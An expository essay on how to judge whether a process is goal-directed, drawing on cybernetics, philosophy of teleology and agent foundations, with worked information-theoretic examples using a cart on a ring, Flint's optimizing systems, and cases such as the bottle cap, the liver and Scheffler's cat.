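# Judging whether a process is goal-directed: starting states, optimisation power and the cost of steering

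## What has to be judged, and the ideas needed to judge it

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to bring about one kind of outcome from many different starting states, and to recover when something gets in the way. People ascribe it to hunting falcons, kidneys, thermostats and heat-seeking missiles, which have almost no parts in common. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) asks what such systems share that makes it appropriate to describe them all as having goals. Someone judging one particular system has to ask, more narrowly, what in its behaviour justifies saying that it aims at something, and how strongly it does so.

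Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, removed much of the mystery from the idea of a goal, which had long looked unscientific because a goal lies in the future and causes come before their effects. In *Goal-directedness*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn use the thermostat as a simple example. When a draught cools the room, the heating comes on and warms the room back up to the setting. Each cause comes before its effect, and next week's temperature has no influence on the thermostat.

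Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with a robot whose job is to get the ball there. A barrier across the slope stops the rolling ball, but a capable robot can lift the ball over it. The system with the robot gets the ball to the bottom despite many more kinds of interference, so Flint considers it more strongly goal-directed.

### Why one observed path settles nothing

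Suppose a car drives from a garage to a football stadium. It may contain software that can find the stadium from anywhere in the city, it may be replaying a fixed list of turns that leads from that garage to the stadium, or a person may be driving. The trip looks the same from the outside in all three cases. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses a similar example to argue that a single trip does not guarantee that the car drives itself, and that only varied starting places and varied traffic can support that claim. If the car with the fixed list of turns started two streets away from the garage, it would not reach the stadium.

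There is also a logical difficulty, because someone can name the exact end point of any path as the target and declare the system a perfect success. *Defining optimization* describes this trick and compares it to the familiar point that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. The essay does not treat the trick as a serious threat, but it does require a good definition to deal with it. The reverse problem arises when nothing happens. Tugby retells an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The crouching fits both the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird.

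In all these cases the missing evidence is in other runs, which show what the system does from other starting states or would do if circumstances changed. A judgement therefore depends on a collection of runs, and describing that collection requires some terms from dynamical systems and information theory.

### States, paths and a cart on a ring

A state is a condition of the system at one moment. The entry *STATE* in Principia Cybernetica Web's online dictionary of cybernetics gives two definitions by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. One is the set of numerical values that the system's variables have at a given instant. The other is broader and covers any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. Neither definition specifies which variables to record, so the observer has to choose them. The following sections use "description" to mean the observer's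 choice of system boundary, variables and level of detail.

A path is the series of states that a system passes through. Ashby (1947) explained how to map a machine's behaviour by experiment. The experimenter starts the machine in an arbitrary configuration, watches how it changes, and traces the changes as a line through a space with one axis for each variable. Repeating this from various starting points gives the machine's whole field of paths. If the machine is determinate, each state has exactly one successor, so paths can merge but cannot fork. A process looks as if it has a goal when its paths merge.

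The simplest case that shows the pattern and allows exact arithmetic is a cart on a circular track with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The cart is equally likely to start each run at any position, so each position has probability 1/8. A list that gives every state a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, is called a probability distribution over states. The track comes in two versions.

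On the level ring, the cart stays where it is until a controller moves it. In each run, the controller shifts the cart forward by 0 to 7 places, with position 0 following position 7, and chooses the shift so that the cart ends at position 3. A cart at position 5, for instance, needs a shift of 6.

The tilted ring has its lowest point at position 0 and no controller. The cart rolls down and friction stops it at the bottom. Even from position 4, the highest point, it rolls down one side or the other and ends at 0.

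| Starting position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level ring: places shifted | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Level ring: final position | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tilted ring: final position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Flint's terms, the target set is the set of outcomes that count as reaching the goal, and the basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends in the target set. The target set contains only position 3 on the level ring and only position 0 on the tilted one. The basin of attraction contains all eight positions on both rings. From here on, "steering" means bringing about the same kind of outcome from different starting states. Most people would hesitate to say that the tilted ring steers anything, but the final positions alone don't justify that hesitation.

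### Entropy

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values and the answer comes out in bits. For k equally likely values it reduces to log₂ k, which is also the largest entropy that k values allow, as Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, shows. The cart's starting position has eight equally likely values and hence 3 bits of entropy. Its final position, on either ring, has one certain value and 0 bits.

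Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, interpreted entropy as uncertainty. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* offers "effective variability" for readers who find that word too subjective. It also repeats Shannon's practical interpretation, that entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value if the questions are chosen well. Finding the cart at the start takes three questions, each asking whether it is in the upper half of the numbered positions that remain.

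An uneven distribution has less entropy than an even one over the same positions. Suppose a worn controller on the level ring brings the cart to position 3 in half the runs and leaves it at each of the other seven positions with probability 1/14. The formula gives an entropy of 2.40 bits. A sensible first question is whether the cart is at 3. Half the time it is, and no more questions are needed. Otherwise, finding it among the other seven positions takes two or three more. The average is 2.43 questions, slightly above the entropy, and closing the gap requires asking about many runs jointly.

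Bits can also measure the entropy of much larger systems. Alex Altair's 2022 essay *Introduction to abstract entropy*, written as groundwork for understanding optimisation, gives a randomly scrambled Rubik's Cube an entropy of about 65 bits. If we know the cube is one move from solved, only 12 states are possible, and the entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. John Baez's *what is entropy* (2024) describes entropy as the information we lack about a situation but could in principle learn, and gives a figure of about 23 bits per molecule for hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure.

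The two rings lower their entropy in different ways. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd write X for the starting state, C for the controller's state and X′ for the final state. They sort the possible actions by their effect on entropy. A one-to-one action, such as moving everything by the same distance, leaves entropy unchanged. An action that sends several starting states to the same final state lowers it. An action with a random result can raise it.

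Each shift on the level ring is one-to-one. If the controller moved the cart by two places in every run, the final position would be as uncertain as the starting one, at 3 bits. The uncertainty falls to zero because the controller uses different shifts for different starting positions. The tilted ring needs no such variation, because the slope alone brings the cart to the same place from all eight starting positions.

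On Samengo's account, a system that behaves in a goal-directed way always lowers its entropy, and wherever entropy falls, an observer can ascribe a goal, namely the small set of final states. The first claim is hard to dispute for cases like these, but the second is very permissive. Both rings lose 3 bits, so they qualify equally, and telling the controller from the slope requires looking at more than the size of the drop.

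### Mutual information

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Witten writes it as

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. It is never negative, it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and it has the same value in both directions.

If a sensor reports only whether the cart's position is odd or even, its report cuts the possible positions from eight to four and the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so it carries 1 bit about the position. The formula also gives 1 bit (3 + 1 − 3 = 1), since the position has 3 bits of uncertainty, the report has 1, and the pair has 3. The pair has no more than the position alone because the report adds nothing once the position is known.

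If the sensor gives the wrong answer in one run out of four, the pair has 3.81 bits of entropy and the mutual information drops to 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what a perfect sensor would provide. Touchette and Lloyd use the mutual information I(X;C) to measure what a controller has learned about the starting state. It is zero when the controller's action does not depend on that state.

### KL divergence

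The last of the measures compares two probability distributions over the same states. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

Witten motivates the divergence D(P‖Q) with a theory that may be wrong. An observer believes that outcomes follow Q, but they actually follow P. After N observations, the observer's theory assigns what has happened a probability of roughly 2 to the power −N·D(P‖Q). The divergence is therefore the rate, in bits per observation, at which evidence against the theory accumulates.

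Suppose the observer of the level ring thinks the cart is equally likely to end at any position, when it always ends at 3. The divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Under the observer's theory, the probability of four runs in a row ending at 3 is 1 in 4,096, or 2⁻¹².

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence. If an observer is certain that the cart always ends at 3, but it can end anywhere on the ring, a single run that ends elsewhere proves the observer wrong, and the divergence of the actual final positions from the predicted ones is infinite. With the worn controller both values are finite, at 0.60 bits for the divergence of its final positions from the even spread and 0.46 bits for that of the even spread from its final positions. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and any use of it has to state which distribution is treated as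 the true one.

Mutual information is a special case of KL divergence. It is the divergence of the actual joint distribution of two variables from the one they would have if they were independent. With the perfect odd-or-even sensor, eight pairs of position and report occur, each with probability 1/8. If position and report were independent, sixteen pairs would occur, each with probability 1/16. Each actual pair is therefore twice as likely as it would be under independence, so the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, as before.

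Witten also proves that ignoring a variable can never increase the divergence. On the level ring, an observer who records only whether the final position is odd finds that it always is, whereas a uniform spread would make it odd half the time. The divergence is then 1 bit instead of 3, because the record is less detailed, even though the cart and the controller are the same.

### The fields involved, and the order of the assessment

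Serious work on the question began with cybernetics in the 1940s, and philosophers of teleology, the study of purposes and ends, soon took it up. Tugby traces this work from Rosenblueth and colleagues in 1943 through Sommerhoff and Braithwaite to Ernest Nagel in 1961. Physicists reached the question through Maxwell's demon, an imagined doorkeeper that sorts the molecules of a gas using what it knows about them. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, uses the language of dynamical systems to interpret goals as a class of attractors, the states towards which a system tends. The essays by Flint and Altair come from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. The question is still open, and *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), which studies lifelike patterns in a simulated world called Lenia, proposes a single spectrum that runs from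 a ball in a bowl, through those patterns, to living things.

This work can be combined into a seven-step assessment. The order is practical, because there is no need to score a system that fails the opening comparison, and a score is meaningless until someone has stated what it is relative to.

1. Start the system from many different states and compare where it ends up. In some of the runs, apply a perturbation, which is a disturbance while the system is running.
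2. Rule out processes that merely settle, as the cart on the tilted ring appears to.
3. Score the outcome by its optimisation power, a measure from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Optimization*: how improbable an outcome at least this good is, in bits, under a baseline distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the process were absent or inactive.
4. Find how much information about the starting state the steering needed. This means comparing a blind policy, a rule for acting that ignores the starting state, with a sighted policy, which depends on it.
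5. Work out what the result cost in energy. The Landauer bound gives the least heat released by erasing one bit, kT ln 2 at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
6. Repeat the judgement under other descriptions and see whether it survives.
7. Ask whether naming a goal allows better predictions than an account of the system that mentions none.

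## Comparing outcomes across starting states

The comparison that opens the assessment takes repeated runs and a record of where each one starts and ends. An experimenter can carry it out on a physical system or on a model of one:

1. Choose a range of starting states and the variables in which to record them.
2. Run the system from each starting state for a set length of time, and record the outcome in the same variables.
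3. Do the runs again with perturbations, such as moving the system while it is on its way.
4. Check whether the outcomes fall in a set much smaller than the set of starting states, both with and without the perturbations.

Two of Flint's examples fail this test because a disturbance changes where they end up. Billiard balls bouncing around a table eventually come to rest, but moving one a few inches while they are in motion will probably leave them in a very different arrangement. A satellite is far more predictable, but a push puts it into a new orbit, and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

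Recording the start and end states with the same variables avoids measuring a false drop in entropy. If the experimenter records the start as one of eight positions on a ring but the end only as odd or even, entropy appears to fall from 3 bits to 1 even for a cart that never moves.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short paper that became central to cybernetics. In that paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as aimed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that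 seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not because its movement has no final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way.

They explain the torpedo by negative feedback, in which the remaining difference between the object's state and the goal controls what the object does next. They suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, since signals from the goal have to guide the behaviour at some time. But they also describe purposeful behaviour without feedback during the act, such as a snake striking at a frog so fast that a nerve signal from the eye could hardly alter the movement once it has begun. The two statements are compatible if the snake gets its signals before it strikes.

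The snake also shows why the procedure needs perturbations as well as varied starts. It can hit frogs at many distances and angles, so it succeeds when only the starting state changes. But it misses if the frog jumps after the strike has begun, whereas a torpedo can turn to follow a ship that changes course.

### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), proposed a more general condition that does not mention feedback. Some earlier circumstance, c, affects both the surroundings, which take the state E(c), and the system, which makes the response R(c). The surroundings and the response together produce a later result. Sommerhoff calls the response directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to a goal G, if E and R both change as c changes and

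- E(c) together with R(c) leads to G for every c in the range, while
- E(c) together with R(c′) fails to lead to G whenever c and c′ differ.

In other words, each response suits the circumstances in which it occurs and would fail in any of the others.

On the level ring, c is the cart's starting position s, which is also the relevant state of the surroundings. The response is a shift of 3 − s places, counted round the ring. Of the 64 possible combinations of position and shift, only the eight that the controller produces bring the cart to position 3. The tilted ring has a cart and a slope but nothing that corresponds to the response. Directive correlation therefore distinguishes the two rings, but applying it requires knowing what happens between start and finish, which a record of starts and outcomes does not contain.

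The index to Ashby's journal, in ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, lists entries on the idea from 1958 to 1963. Some restate it in set theory, and one from 1961 deals with getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation, which is close to the problem of the tilted ring.

### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers of science used the same pattern to define two marks of goal-directedness. As Tugby summarises them, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances in ways that keep it on course. Braithwaite in 1953 and Nagel in 1961 each gave formal versions. Neither definition refers to a purpose, so an observer can test for plasticity by varying the starting state, and for persistence by disturbing the system,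 without first assuming that the system has a goal.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes Nagel's textbook case, in which the body regulates the water content of human blood with the goal of keeping it at 90 per cent. Nagel also adopted a requirement from Sommerhoff, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law, as in cases like the tilted ring.

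A disturbance in Tugby's sense is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated, and many perturbations do not qualify. A draught tests a thermostat only if the room would have gone cold with the heating off, which the experimenter can check only by switching the heating off and letting the draught in. Without such a check, the system may look persistent only because the perturbations were harmless.

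In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea still use both marks but define them by a trajectory instead of an outcome. For them, persistence is the tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation, and plasticity is the tendency to find it from various starting points. Their example is a dung beetle, which collects a ball of dung and then has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle crosses stones and grass, sometimes turns back briefly to get round an obstacle, and moves away from the pile wherever it started. It has no particular destination, so a definition based on a final location would fit it badly.

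Experimenters found a limit to the beetle's persistence by fitting beetles with shields that hid the sky. The shielded beetles could not find their way from the pile, because they rely on polarised light overhead. No number of stones in the path would have revealed this dependence. Babcock and McShea conclude that goal-directed things are guided by a larger field around them, and they accept that this makes a rock falling down a well goal-directed to a minimal degree.

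### Flint's optimizing system

In 2020 Flint described the pattern in terms of dynamical systems and called any system that shows it an "optimizing system". In his fullest definition, such a system tends to evolve towards a target set of states from any state in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when perturbed. A second wording describes a process in which some part of the universe moves predictably towards a small target set from anywhere in a broad basin, despite perturbations. A third describes a physically closed system that contains both the thing doing the optimising and the thing it acts on.

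An observer can leave out the robot that is pushing a ball if the wording lets them consider just a part of the universe, but not if it requires a closed system. Only the fullest wording explicitly requires the basin to be larger than the target set. This requirement excludes a rock on a beach, which just stays a rock. It also excludes a device whose only aim is to keep a chess set in one position and which does nothing once someone has moved a piece, although many people would say that such a device has a goal. None of the wordings specifies how much larger the basin has to be.

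Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. He measures a system's robustness by how many dimensions it can be perturbed along, and how far, without changing where it tends to end up. For example, a self-driving car can still reach its destination if it is moved to a different street, but it may not if a critical part of its computer's memory is changed.

His clearest example is a short program that computes the square root of two by finding the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with an estimate, calculates the slope of the function there, moves the estimate a little way downhill, and repeats. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). If each step is 0.05 times the slope, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching √2, or about 1.414.

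If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.2, and from there it goes through the same values as before. Flint points out that this is unusual, because in most programs overwriting a variable halfway through has no effect, produces a wrong answer or makes the program crash.

Flint takes the basin of attraction to be every number that the computer can represent, but the basin is smaller than that. With the step size used here, every starting estimate above 0 and below about 2.6 leads to √2. An estimate of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero. An estimate of −1 leads to −√2, which minimises the function equally well, so that run succeeds only if the target set includes −√2. An estimate of 10 jumps to −186 and then to more than a million. Even for a program of a few lines, finding the basin requires testing starting estimates that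 seem unlikely to succeed.

### Many starts and few ends as a fall in entropy

Samengo describes the pattern in terms of entropy. Before DNA replicates, the free nucleotides, its building blocks, may be in any of a vast number of arrangements in the surrounding solution. Afterwards they form one particular sequence. Because many initial states lead to one final state, nobody can work out the initial state from the final one, and the entropy of the nucleotides' arrangement has fallen. She allows for several acceptable end states and for occasional failures, such as copying errors, because their effect is small compared with the total fall in entropy. The lost information about the starting state must leave the system, which affects how much energy the process needs.

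In a determinate system, the final entropy cannot exceed the starting entropy, and the two are equal only if each possible starting state leads to a different outcome.

Whether goal-directed behaviour lowers entropy depends on how the runs begin and what the observer records, although Samengo holds that it always does. If the cart on the level ring starts every run at position 3, its entropy is 0 bits before and after, even though the controller is the same. When beetles leave a single pile in different directions, they spread out and the entropy of their positions rises, but the entropy of their headings relative to the pile falls if they start out facing all ways.

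### Does every fall in entropy reveal a goal?

Samengo's converse claim is that an observer can ascribe a goal whenever entropy falls. But the observer must first verify that a broad set of starting states leads to a small set of final states.

Without the condition, the converse would count almost any process as goal-directed. For example, a catch on the level ring might move the cart from position 7 to position 6 and leave it alone everywhere else. The entropy would fall from 3 bits to 2.75, and an observer could claim that the system's goal is to be anywhere but 7. A computer instruction that sets a 64-bit variable to zero causes a much larger drop, of 64 bits if all values were equally likely beforehand.

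The size of the fall in entropy is also a poor guide to how reliably a system reaches a particular position. The worn controller from the earlier example brings the cart to position 3 in half the runs, and the entropy falls by 0.60 bits. Another mechanism moves the cart from each odd position to the preceding even position. This lowers the entropy by a full bit, but the cart ends at any given even position in only a quarter of the runs. If the target is "any even position", the mechanism succeeds every time. The entropy figure alone does not show which target the observer should use.

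The converse is much more reasonable with her condition attached. But that condition already requires comparing starting states with outcomes, so the entropy adds a way to measure the result but no independent evidence of a goal. Choosing the target from the final states also brings back the trick of naming an end point as the goal. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the target set from one batch of runs and then testing it on a fresh batch of starting states.

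### Choosing the starts, the disturbances and the stopping time

Every basin has an edge, and Flint's ball rolls to the middle of the valley only if it starts inside the valley. If all the starting states tested are well inside the basin's edge, the results can't show whether the basin is narrow or wide. Other variables, such as the traffic in the car example, are usually worth changing as well as the obvious one.

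If the experimenter stops the runs too early, a slow system will seem to have no target. Running them too long is also a problem, because any sealed system eventually uses up its power source and decays, so none of Flint's examples stays at its target indefinitely. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or judging the system only up to a stated time.

Some systems never reach their target, however long they run. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but overshoots, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement, who spills a glass of water as it nears the mouth. The square-root program can fail in the same way. If each step is 0.15 times the slope and the first estimate is 1.4, the next four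 estimates are 1.434, 1.386, 1.452 and 1.358, each further from √2 than the last. The program fails the test because its corrections, although in the right direction, are too large.

Tugby calls this the problem of failure. If only observed success counts as evidence, it is hard to distinguish a system that aims at something and always misses from one that aims at nothing. A partial answer is to change the system slightly and test it again, since the program succeeds with smaller steps. But that changes the question to what a modified system would do, and someone has to justify the modification.

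People fail the test for other reasons. Okasha notes that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up when an action fails, so persistence and plasticity hardly describe all deliberate human behaviour. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, accept coherent abandonment as one proper way for an action to end. They also require that an action begin in relation to its goal, and treat compensating for perturbations as only one of several requirements. Comparing outcomes would count a sensible decision to stop as a failure to reach the goal. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a system tends towards some outcome than failing it is evidence that the system has no goal.

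### Whether "towards" needs a distance

In Flint's definition, a system evolves towards its target set. If "towards" means that the system eventually reaches the set, the observer only has to decide which states belong to it. If it means that the system gets closer, the observer needs a measure of distance, or at least a ranking of states from worse to better.

A badly chosen distance measure can give the wrong answer. On the level ring, a cart that starts at position 4 is one place from its target at 3. The controller can only move it forwards, so it first travels through 5, 6, 7, 0, 1 and 2, and at 7 it is four places away. An observer measuring the shortest way round would conclude that the cart was heading in the wrong direction. If the observer counted the forward places left to go instead, the distance would fall by one at every step, from 7 to 0. The right measure depends on how the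 system can move, which the observer may not know in advance.

An ordering of states is more useful than a target set when the goal has no fixed end point. Flint admits that a person trying to make money has no fixed target, because a larger bank balance is always better, and the same is true of someone trying to travel as fast as possible. In these cases the observer can check whether runs from different starting states end high in the ordering, and can still perturb the process along the way. Some people would therefore drop the target set entirely. Keeping it means that, for a thermostat or a cart, the observer need not rank all the failure states.

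### The test on the two rings

Without perturbations, the two rings pass the test equally well, since each brings the cart to a single position from all eight starts.

A controller that reads the cart's position only once cannot correct for later perturbations. Suppose that someone pushes the cart two places forward after the controller has chosen its shift. The controller carries out the shift regardless, and the cart ends at 5. If the push is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7 places, the final position has 3 bits of uncertainty, the same as the starting position. On the tilted ring, the cart still rolls down to 0 from wherever the push leaves it.

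This result also answers the objection that the perturbation clause in Flint's definition is redundant. Perturbing a system can reveal a variable that was left out of the description of its state. If the state includes everything that affects what happens next, a perturbation just restarts the system from a new state, and the clause adds nothing as long as that state is in the basin. The cart's position seemed to be a complete state, and all eight positions were in the basin, but the controller also stores a shift that it has yet to carry out. Only eight of the 64 combinations of position and remaining shift lead to 3, and almost any push moves the cart out of those eight.

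A better controller reads the position again after the push and corrects the shift. The cart on the level ring then always ends at 3, with or without a push, just as the cart on the tilted ring always ends at 0. Both entropies again fall from 3 bits to 0, and someone who saw only the starts, pushes and final positions could not tell which ring has the controller.

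## Telling steering from mere settling

Many systems, such as the tilted ring, reach a fixed outcome from many starting states, though few people would say they have a goal. Other systems plainly have a goal but do badly on a test that compares starting states with outcomes. Philosophers and agent foundations researchers have collected examples of both kinds and proposed extra conditions to deal with them.

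### Balls, black holes and metal bars

A ball in a valley behaves like the tilted ring. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone moves it or changes its speed on the way. Flint counts it as an optimizing system, but a weak one because it copes with so few kinds of change. A cube in its place, for example, would not roll down.

Flint gives much the same answer about a galaxy with a large black hole added at its centre. If the black hole keeps drawing in matter, the galaxy counts as a system optimising for a big black hole. A large planet that pulls in the smaller planets around it also counts as an optimising system. Flint concedes that a black hole doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles, and that his definition is therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

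A metal bar is a harder case. Heat spreads from its hot end to its cold end until the temperature is uniform, and if someone then warms the middle with a match, the temperature evens out again. One possible reply is to apply Flint's argument about the universe as a whole. The universe tends towards maximum entropy, but he says it is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all possible states are close to maximum entropy, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin.

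Whether this reply works for the bar depends on how the observer counts states. Suppose a model bar has 100 atoms, 50 in each half, and 50 of the atoms carry one unit of energy each while the others carry none. The left half can hold anything from 0 to 50 units, so there are 51 possible splits. If "nearly even" means that the left half holds between 20 and 30 units, only 11 of the 51 splits qualify, and the target set looks small. But those 11 splits contain about 97 per cent of all the ways to arrange the energy among the atoms, so an observer who counts arrangements will conclude that the target set covers almost all the possible states.

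Daniel C explains in an essay on optimisation and thermodynamics that the laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so two different detailed states of an isolated system never turn into the same one. Many starts can lead to one end only in a part of the system, or in a description that leaves out detail, and the differences between the starts must remain elsewhere. On the tilted ring, they remain in the heat that friction produces from the cart's motion. On the level ring, they remain in the controller's record of its shift, since a shift of 6 means that the cart began at 5.

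*Defining optimization* raises the related difficulty that an ergodic system never stays at a target permanently, because its path eventually spreads out over all the states open to it. If energy moves at random between the atoms of the model bar, the bar will spend about 3 per cent of its time outside the nearly even range, however long it has had to settle. The essay suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a path, which fits Flint's proposal to judge a system only up to a stated time.

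### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, used his two best-known examples to criticise a different kind of definition. On that definition, a system optimises for something if there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets this condition because it keeps water in the bottle that would otherwise evaporate or spill, yet it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

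Flint's definition gives the right answer here because it compares starting states instead of comparing the cap with its absence. The water stays inside only if it starts inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. A drop placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. But the cap does pass the same test with respect to its own shape, because it springs back when someone squeezes it slightly.

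The liver is a harder case because it is a complicated organ that does regulate things. A person whose liver stopped working would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise its owner's bank balance much further. The definition Filan criticises would therefore make the liver an optimiser of income. He agrees that the liver optimises various bodily functions, but not income.

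Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimising need not have an answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He seems to dismiss the question too quickly, since surgeons and engineers often ask what a particular part regulates and get useful answers. They can find out by disturbing one quantity at a time. If blood sugar falls, the liver releases more sugar. If a thief empties the person's bank account, the liver does not respond. By this test the liver regulates blood sugar but not income, even though the person's income depends on the liver.

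Filan later found a case in which comparison with absence fails in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person freely chooses to commit a murder, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to do it anyway. In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player is trying to win, and the champion Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him. If the player vanished or started to play badly, Shin would take over and play better. Removing the player would therefore improve his side's chances, so the comparison wrongly suggests that he was trying to lose.

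A reply beneath the essay suggests that the player may be doing badly at one goal, a win for his side by any means, and well at another, winning the game himself. The reply admits that this does not handle mistakes properly, since the player does not know that Shin is there. Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the case, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker than the player. An observer can start the player from many board positions and see whether he still tends to win, without removing him.

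### Systems with goals that seem to fail

Some programs find the lowest point of a function without searching. For x² − 6x + 10, such a program works out the slope, 2x − 6, sets it to zero and solves for x, which gives 3. Unlike the square-root program, it has no estimate that moves closer to the answer. Critics of Flint's definition have objected that it requires a starting state and an ending state from the same set, and this solver seems to have neither.

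One can answer that the solver runs on a computer, whose memory has a state before and after the run. The memory cell for the answer holds 3 at the end, whatever number it held at the start. But a program that always writes 3 would do equally well, so the comparison is informative only if the experimenter also varies the function. Given x² − 10x + 30, the solver writes 5, while the other program still writes 3. But if someone changes the 6 in the slope to an 8 halfway through, the solver writes 4 and never corrects the mistake. It resembles the controller that reads the cart's position only once, which succeeds from every start but cannot recover from a push.

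The device that keeps a chess set in one position fails because its target set and its basin are the same. A wider description of the state can help. Suppose the device blocks any hand that reaches for the pieces. If the state includes the hand's position as well as the pieces', the device can start from many combinations of the two and bring about the same result, an undisturbed board with no hand near it. But less impressive protection would then count too, such as a glass dome over the board, which turns hands away much as the cap keeps water in. Something more is needed to distinguish the device from the dome.

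Ranking states by speed would deal with an agent that always wants to go faster, but Flint worries that someone can invent a ranking to fit any behaviour. He would at least want to measure how tightly a ranking constrains the system, so that a ranking with all states equal scores zero. A simpler remedy is to choose several speeds in advance and treat each as the minimum for a target set. A driver who gets above 50 kilometres an hour from most starting states, and above 100 from many of them, passes two ordinary tests, neither of which requires a top speed.

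### Scheffler's missing objects and multiple goals

Scheffler's 1959 objections concern systems that may have a goal no outcome reveals. In one example, a cat sits at an empty mousehole. It can't reach the final relation to another object that Rosenblueth and colleagues required, because there is no mouse, but it may want a mouse just as much as if the hole were occupied.

The natural reply is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. Tugby finds that the most obvious versions of this reply either have counterexamples or become empty. They become empty if an observer has too much freedom to imagine changes. The observer can then say that a stone would reach the pond if the ground sloped that way, and so credit the stone with the goal of reaching the pond. The imagined change has to supply the missing object and leave the system unchanged, and the observer must still decide where the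 system ends.

Scheffler's problem of several goals is harder to solve in this way. The waiting cat would pounce on a mouse if one appeared, but it would probably also pounce on a bird that landed beside it, so imagining success gives the same answer for both goals. Moving the mice and the birds separately would help more. If the cat starts waiting at a hole across the room when the mice move there, but doesn't change where it waits when the birds move, the mice explain its behaviour better. This test fails when two candidate goals always go together, such as catching a mouse and eating it. Feeding the cat first might separate those two, but other pairs of goals may be impossible to separate.

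### Requiring independent variables

Several conditions might separate the remaining cases. Not everyone who proposed them meant them as strict requirements, but an observer can apply each one to the rings and to a thermostat.

| Condition | Tilted ring | Level ring | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling variables independent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engine separable from object | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
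| Small change gives a new target | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Resists many kinds of disturbance | Some | Some | Some |
| Learns how its surroundings work | No | No | No |

Nagel required the variables that control the outcome to be independent. At any moment, the value of one must be compatible with any value of the others, within the system's working limits. In his blood example, the kidneys can remove surplus water and the muscles can supply water when there is too little. No law of nature ties a particular level of kidney activity to a particular state of the muscles, so the body's organisation is responsible when the two work together to keep the blood's water content steady.

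The tilted ring fails this condition. Once the track is in place, the cart's position determines the slope's force on it, so a cart at position 6 cannot be subject to the force at position 2. On the level ring, a cart at position 6 could receive any of the eight shifts, and it receives a shift of 5 only because the controller selects it. In a room with a thermostat, the heating could run while the room is hot, for example if the switch were jammed on.

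One objection to Nagel's condition is that the variables are not independent while the system is working, since a thermostat makes the heating depend on the temperature. The condition therefore has to concern the combinations that would be possible without the mechanism that links the variables. But someone could also rebuild the slope and change the force on a cart at position 6, so the observer has to treat the track as fixed and the controller as removable. That is reasonable, since one can disconnect the controller and leave the cart and track as they are, but it is still a choice about where to draw the boundary.

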